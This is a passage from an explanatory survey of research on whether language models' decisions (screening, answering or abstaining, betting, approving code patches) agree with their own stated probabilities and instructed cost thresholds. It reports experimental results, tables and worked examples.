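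When it isn't practical to ask for the probability separately from the decision, training may help. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues fine-tuned their small models to repeat, in the decision prompt, the probability they had given without costs, and to choose the action it implied. For models that answered directly, this reduced the shift in stated probability from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. The improvement carried over well to new ways of presenting the costs, but the remaining shift was two to three times as large in subjects that the training had not covered. Because the models learn to repeat their original estimates, this training doesn't correct estimates that were inaccurate to begin with.

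A simpler option, which Kudum and colleagues mention but did not test, is to have the model state a probability before the prompt reveals the costs. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to keep an earlier answer when the prompt shows it as their own. Although this tendency is a fault when new evidence arrives, it could be useful when the only new information is a cost.

Separating the probability estimate from the error costs works much better when the probabilities distinguish the cases well. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), models estimated the probability that patients in written case descriptions needed emergency care, without being told about costs. Their AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 with borderline cases excluded. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, but because they ranked the patients well, a threshold chosen from cases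 that doctors had already reviewed could compensate. The code reviewers ranked patches much less reliably.

The code approves no patches at ten to one partly because the benchmark's failure rate is high. When half of all patches fail, a reviewer needs evidence that is ten times as likely for a working patch as for a failing one before it can accept, and the real checker's all-clear is far weaker than that. In a project where 10% of patches fail, the same all-clear would lower the probability of failure from 0.10 to 0.072, which is below the threshold of 0.091, so the code could accept the patch.

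## Acting on a stated threshold

A model can state a sound probability and then act against its instructions. In code review, where the prompt gave the threshold, decisions agreed with the reviewers' own stated probabilities 74% to 98% of the time. This rate measures how often a model breaks the rule, but not what rule it follows instead. Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds models actually use from the models' choices across many cases.

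### Inferring a threshold from choices

Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case. In three of them, the model estimates how likely something is, for example that a patient has chronic kidney disease. It answers with a number, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In another prompt, the model makes a decision without being given a rule. The decision is whether to screen the patient, whether to vote out a Werewolf player, or which of two conditions researchers should test in a new social science experiment. In the remaining twelve, the model makes that decision under four thresholds, each worded in three ways.

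For a 20% threshold, the three equivalent wordings look like this, where p is the probability that the patient has kidney disease.

| Wording | Expected advantage of acting | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 20% | not needed | p ≥ 0.20 |
| A miss costs four times as much as a false alarm | 4p − (1 − p) | p ≥ 0.20 |
| A bet wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not | 4p − (1 − p) | p ≥ 0.20 |

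At p = 0.30, screening lowers expected cost by 0.5 units, and the bet gains 0.5 points on average. Replacing the 4 with 2, 9 or 19 changes the threshold to 33.3%, 10% or 5%, respectively.

To find out where a model switches, Smolin and Wilder use the hidden degree of belief, z, that they infer for each case. The model's stated probabilities scatter around z, which fixes the scale, and its decisions depend on z through

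log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

with separate values of a and b for each decision prompt. They estimate these values on one set of cases and test the predictions on another. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, and adding a second hidden number hardly improved them.

The model's real threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not, and the log-odds of that value are −a/b. Suppose a model is instructed to act at 0.20, and its choices give a = 1.7 and b = 2. Then −a/b is −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30, so the model's real threshold is higher than the stated one. The larger b is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting. With b = 2, this model would still fail to act in 15% of cases where z is 0.50, whereas a model that strictly followed the rule would always act.

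Smolin and Wilder plot the thresholds of three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds but changed those of the weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under a stated threshold or a ratio of costs.

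A model's inferred thresholds could also be higher than the instructed ones because it states probabilities that are too high, even if it acts on a good estimate and applies the rule correctly. This would raise the thresholds for all three wordings together, because all three are measured on the same scale, so differences between wordings must come from how the model handles the instruction. Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could be rational for someone who dislikes risk, so the higher betting thresholds aren't necessarily mistakes.

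For the strongest models, the instructed threshold and the inferred belief were enough to predict decisions under a wording left out of the fit or in a new domain. The weaker models' decisions were much harder to predict this way.

### Answering or abstaining

The decision can also be whether to answer a question. Moon tested this with a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns t, the stated threshold. If a model assigns its answer a 0.60 probability of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.60 points, so it should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.75.

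The main test covered 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), saved at three stages of training. Moon asked them trivia questions, followed by an instruction to abstain if the probability of being correct was below a threshold t. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained. It also includes some larger models that Moon tested separately.

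| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With the extra line, t = 0.5 | With the extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, as released | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, as released | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models abstained about as often under a lenient rule as under a strict one. Testing them with this line at a single threshold could therefore give the false impression that they were following a strict rule. Even when the prompt gave no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

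The flat abstention rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. Abstaining that often may also have been justified. The released OLMo 3 would have been following the rule if its confidence was below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions, and it got only 32% of those questions right when it had to guess. But across the 12 versions, a model using a calibrated confidence score at t = 0.5 would have answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, so the models were abstaining too much at that threshold. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room to abstain more, and their abstention rates rose by about three percentage points.

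Without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered average abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. The models' decisions on individual questions show the problem more clearly. No fixed belief can explain a model answering a question when t is 0.9 but declining it when t is 0.75, because answering requires its probability of being right to be above 0.9 and declining requires it to be no higher than 0.75. Across five thresholds, the decisions on between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the version, were inconsistent with any fixed belief.

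Moon acknowledges that the threshold might have changed the model's belief, as the cost policy did in code review. If a model gave its answer a 0.70 chance of being correct under the 0.75 rule and a 0.92 chance under the 0.9 rule, it would be applying both rules correctly to an unstable belief. Unstable decisions could also cause some reversals, although Moon always took the model's most probable output, which removes ordinary sampling noise.

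### Supplying the probability

Moon separated these possibilities by giving the model the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated chance from 20% to 95% that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain, which it could do by comparing two numbers without estimating anything.

Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should change the decision when the stated chance is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, but not when it is 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon measured how far the model's probability of giving the answer fell in each case, then calculated

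responsiveness = average fall at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% − average fall at 20%, 40% and 95%.

A model scores 1 if it follows the rule perfectly, since its probability of answering falls from 1 to 0 in the middle cases and stays the same in the others, and 0 if it ignores t. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The measure also penalises gradual switching, so a model with exactly the right thresholds could score as little as 0.22, but the observed average is still far below that.

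The OLMo 3 versions mostly accepted the supplied probability, but Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own judgment of the answer, so their low scores may partly reflect disagreement with the number. When the prompt left out the question and answer and mentioned only an unnamed quiz question, average responsiveness rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. They could therefore apply part of the rule to numbers alone, but did so much less when the prompt included their own answer.

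Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 in the version with their own answers, but their abstention hardly changed when they had to judge their own chances. A model that compares a supplied probability with a threshold won't necessarily do the same with its own confidence.

Larger models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. In Gemma 3 27B, boosting the internal activation pattern associated with high confidence reduced abstention, and suppressing it increased abstention, which is good evidence that confidence affects the choice.

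However, a model can use its confidence without using the stated threshold correctly. According to Moon, the models in that study abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so a model's best guess should have at least a 25% chance of being right, and GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold.

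A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to answer more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports this result for four models tested without written reasoning. The study recorded each model's confidence before offering the option to abstain. If confidence mainly reflects readiness to answer, its agreement with the model's action is not evidence that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

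### Could the stated probability be the belief behind the action?

The experiments so far compare a model's actions with a rule it was told to follow. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* instead tests whether any sensible decision-maker who believed the model's stated probabilities could have acted as the model did. The test doesn't assume anything about how the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error.

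Such a decision-maker must meet two conditions. First, its action should reveal nothing about the true outcome beyond what its stated probability reveals. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of disease, and 30 of them have it. If the model diagnoses the disease in 20 patients, and 12 of those 20 are ill compared with 18 of the other 80, its diagnoses contain information that its stated probabilities left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, its choices must shift towards actions that are more valuable when the disease is present.

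In tasks on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, the models diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or declined to decide. They gave their probabilities and actions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the condition on information. The table shows how much the squared error in predicting the true diagnosis fell when the researchers used the action as well as the stated probability.

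| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The condition on choices held up better. In nine combinations the choices clearly shifted in the right direction, and in six the data were compatible with no shift between some levels of probability. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

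Noise in the stated probabilities could explain at least some of the information that the actions add. Suppose a model has hidden beliefs of 0.20 that one patient is ill and 0.40 that another is, but says 0.30 both times. If it acts on the hidden beliefs, its actions will help predict who is ill, even though the same beliefs produced the stated numbers. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the model acts on some unrelated belief.

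Meeting both conditions would not prove that a model believes what it says, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still meet them. It also would not show that the model follows instructions, since a model that always acts at 0.40 could meet both conditions perfectly while ignoring an instruction to act at 0.10.

The decision prompts that Yamin and colleagues gave to small models test this more directly, because each answer contains both a probability and an action. In one prompt, a model decides whether to support a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropping out is above 0.091. A model that puts the probability at 0.40 and withholds support contradicts itself, whether or not 0.40 is a good estimate.

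When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. When the prompt told them to compare the expected values in writing, the rate fell to 5–8% for the three best models, Gemma 4 12B and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. It was still 15–50% for the others.

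The models also acted when there was no threshold to apply. In some prompts, Yamin and colleagues replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the support takes about 45 minutes, which left too little information to determine a decision. When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

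### Bets against stated confidence

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar rule with bets on real events. Seven models gave their confidence that various events on Metaculus would happen. They then received the forecasts as market prices and were told to bet to maximise either expected money or expected log wealth.

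The market price serves as the decision threshold. If a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens costs 0.80, a model should buy it only if it assigns the event a probability above 0.80. A model that assigns 0.70 should bet against the event, even though that probability is above 0.50, because a ticket against the event costs 0.20 and, at the model's probability, is worth 0.30 on average.

No model bet in the direction of its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against it. When the goal was to maximize log wealth, most models' bets were further from the optimal size than a bet of zero. Yet most of the models could bet correctly on simple artificial problems such as a fair coin.

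Bets in the wrong direction can't be explained by a model moving its belief towards the market price, though it might reasonably have done so because the prompt called the market fair. If the model with a belief of 0.70 moves halfway to the price of 0.80, it reaches 0.75 and should still bet against the event, but with less money. Random variation can reverse a bet when belief and price are close, but it can't by itself make a model wrong more than half the time.

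The models may back whichever outcome they think is more likely, without comparing its probability with its price. The model with a belief of 0.70 would then buy the ticket at 0.80 and lose 0.10 on average. This would fit Pal and colleagues' finding that the models mostly bet in the same direction under both goals. A fair coin wouldn't expose the mistake, because neither side is more likely. Counting how often the wrong bets backed the outcome the model thought more likely would test this explanation.

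### Capability, task and wording

The best evidence that capability matters comes from Smolin and Wilder, because all nine of their models answered the same prompts. Stronger models followed the instructed thresholds more closely and were less sensitive to wording. Results for Kalai and colleagues' abstention rule also suggest that capability matters. Moon reports that four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, while Moon's small models did not. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four scored below a model that always abstains. Under the scoring rule, this means their answers were right less often than the threshold required. Either they overestimated their chances of being right, or they answered even when their own estimates were below the threshold.

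Some models look more capable partly because they were allowed to reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder told every model to give its reasoning first, while Moon's extra line allowed only an answer or "I abstain". Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning directly, keeping the models and cases the same. It removed most of the contradictions in their best models, while using a larger model without it helped little. Differences in reasoning could therefore explain much of the gap between Smolin and Wilder's results and Moon's.

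How closely a model's actions follow its confidence can also depend on the task. A model deciding whether to screen a patient can find the evidence in the prompt, but a model deciding whether to answer a trivia question has to judge its own knowledge. Qwen3-14B's results support this distinction, since it responded to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability and barely did so when it had to judge for itself. Although GPT-4o's bets often contradicted its confidence, it usually kept its more confident answers when a user challenged them. On Pal and colleagues' scale, where 1 means that a model always became more likely to keep an answer as its confidence rose and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

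If the threshold isn't stated, the model also has to work it out. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the penalties for a wrong answer implied thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models declined hardly any more questions as the penalty rose. But stating the threshold doesn't solve the problem, as the results from Moon's models show.

In Moon's models, small changes in wording often affected abstention more than the threshold did. With t at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced average abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Stating the rule as penalty points gave 24%, and permitting the model to say "I don't know" without giving a threshold gave 55%.

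Training has not removed this dependence on wording. Fine-tuning by Yamin and colleagues made models' actions agree better with their stated probabilities. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the training data left out a whole class of presentations, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases.

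Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in the fine-tuning, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, this version answered 93% at 0.75.
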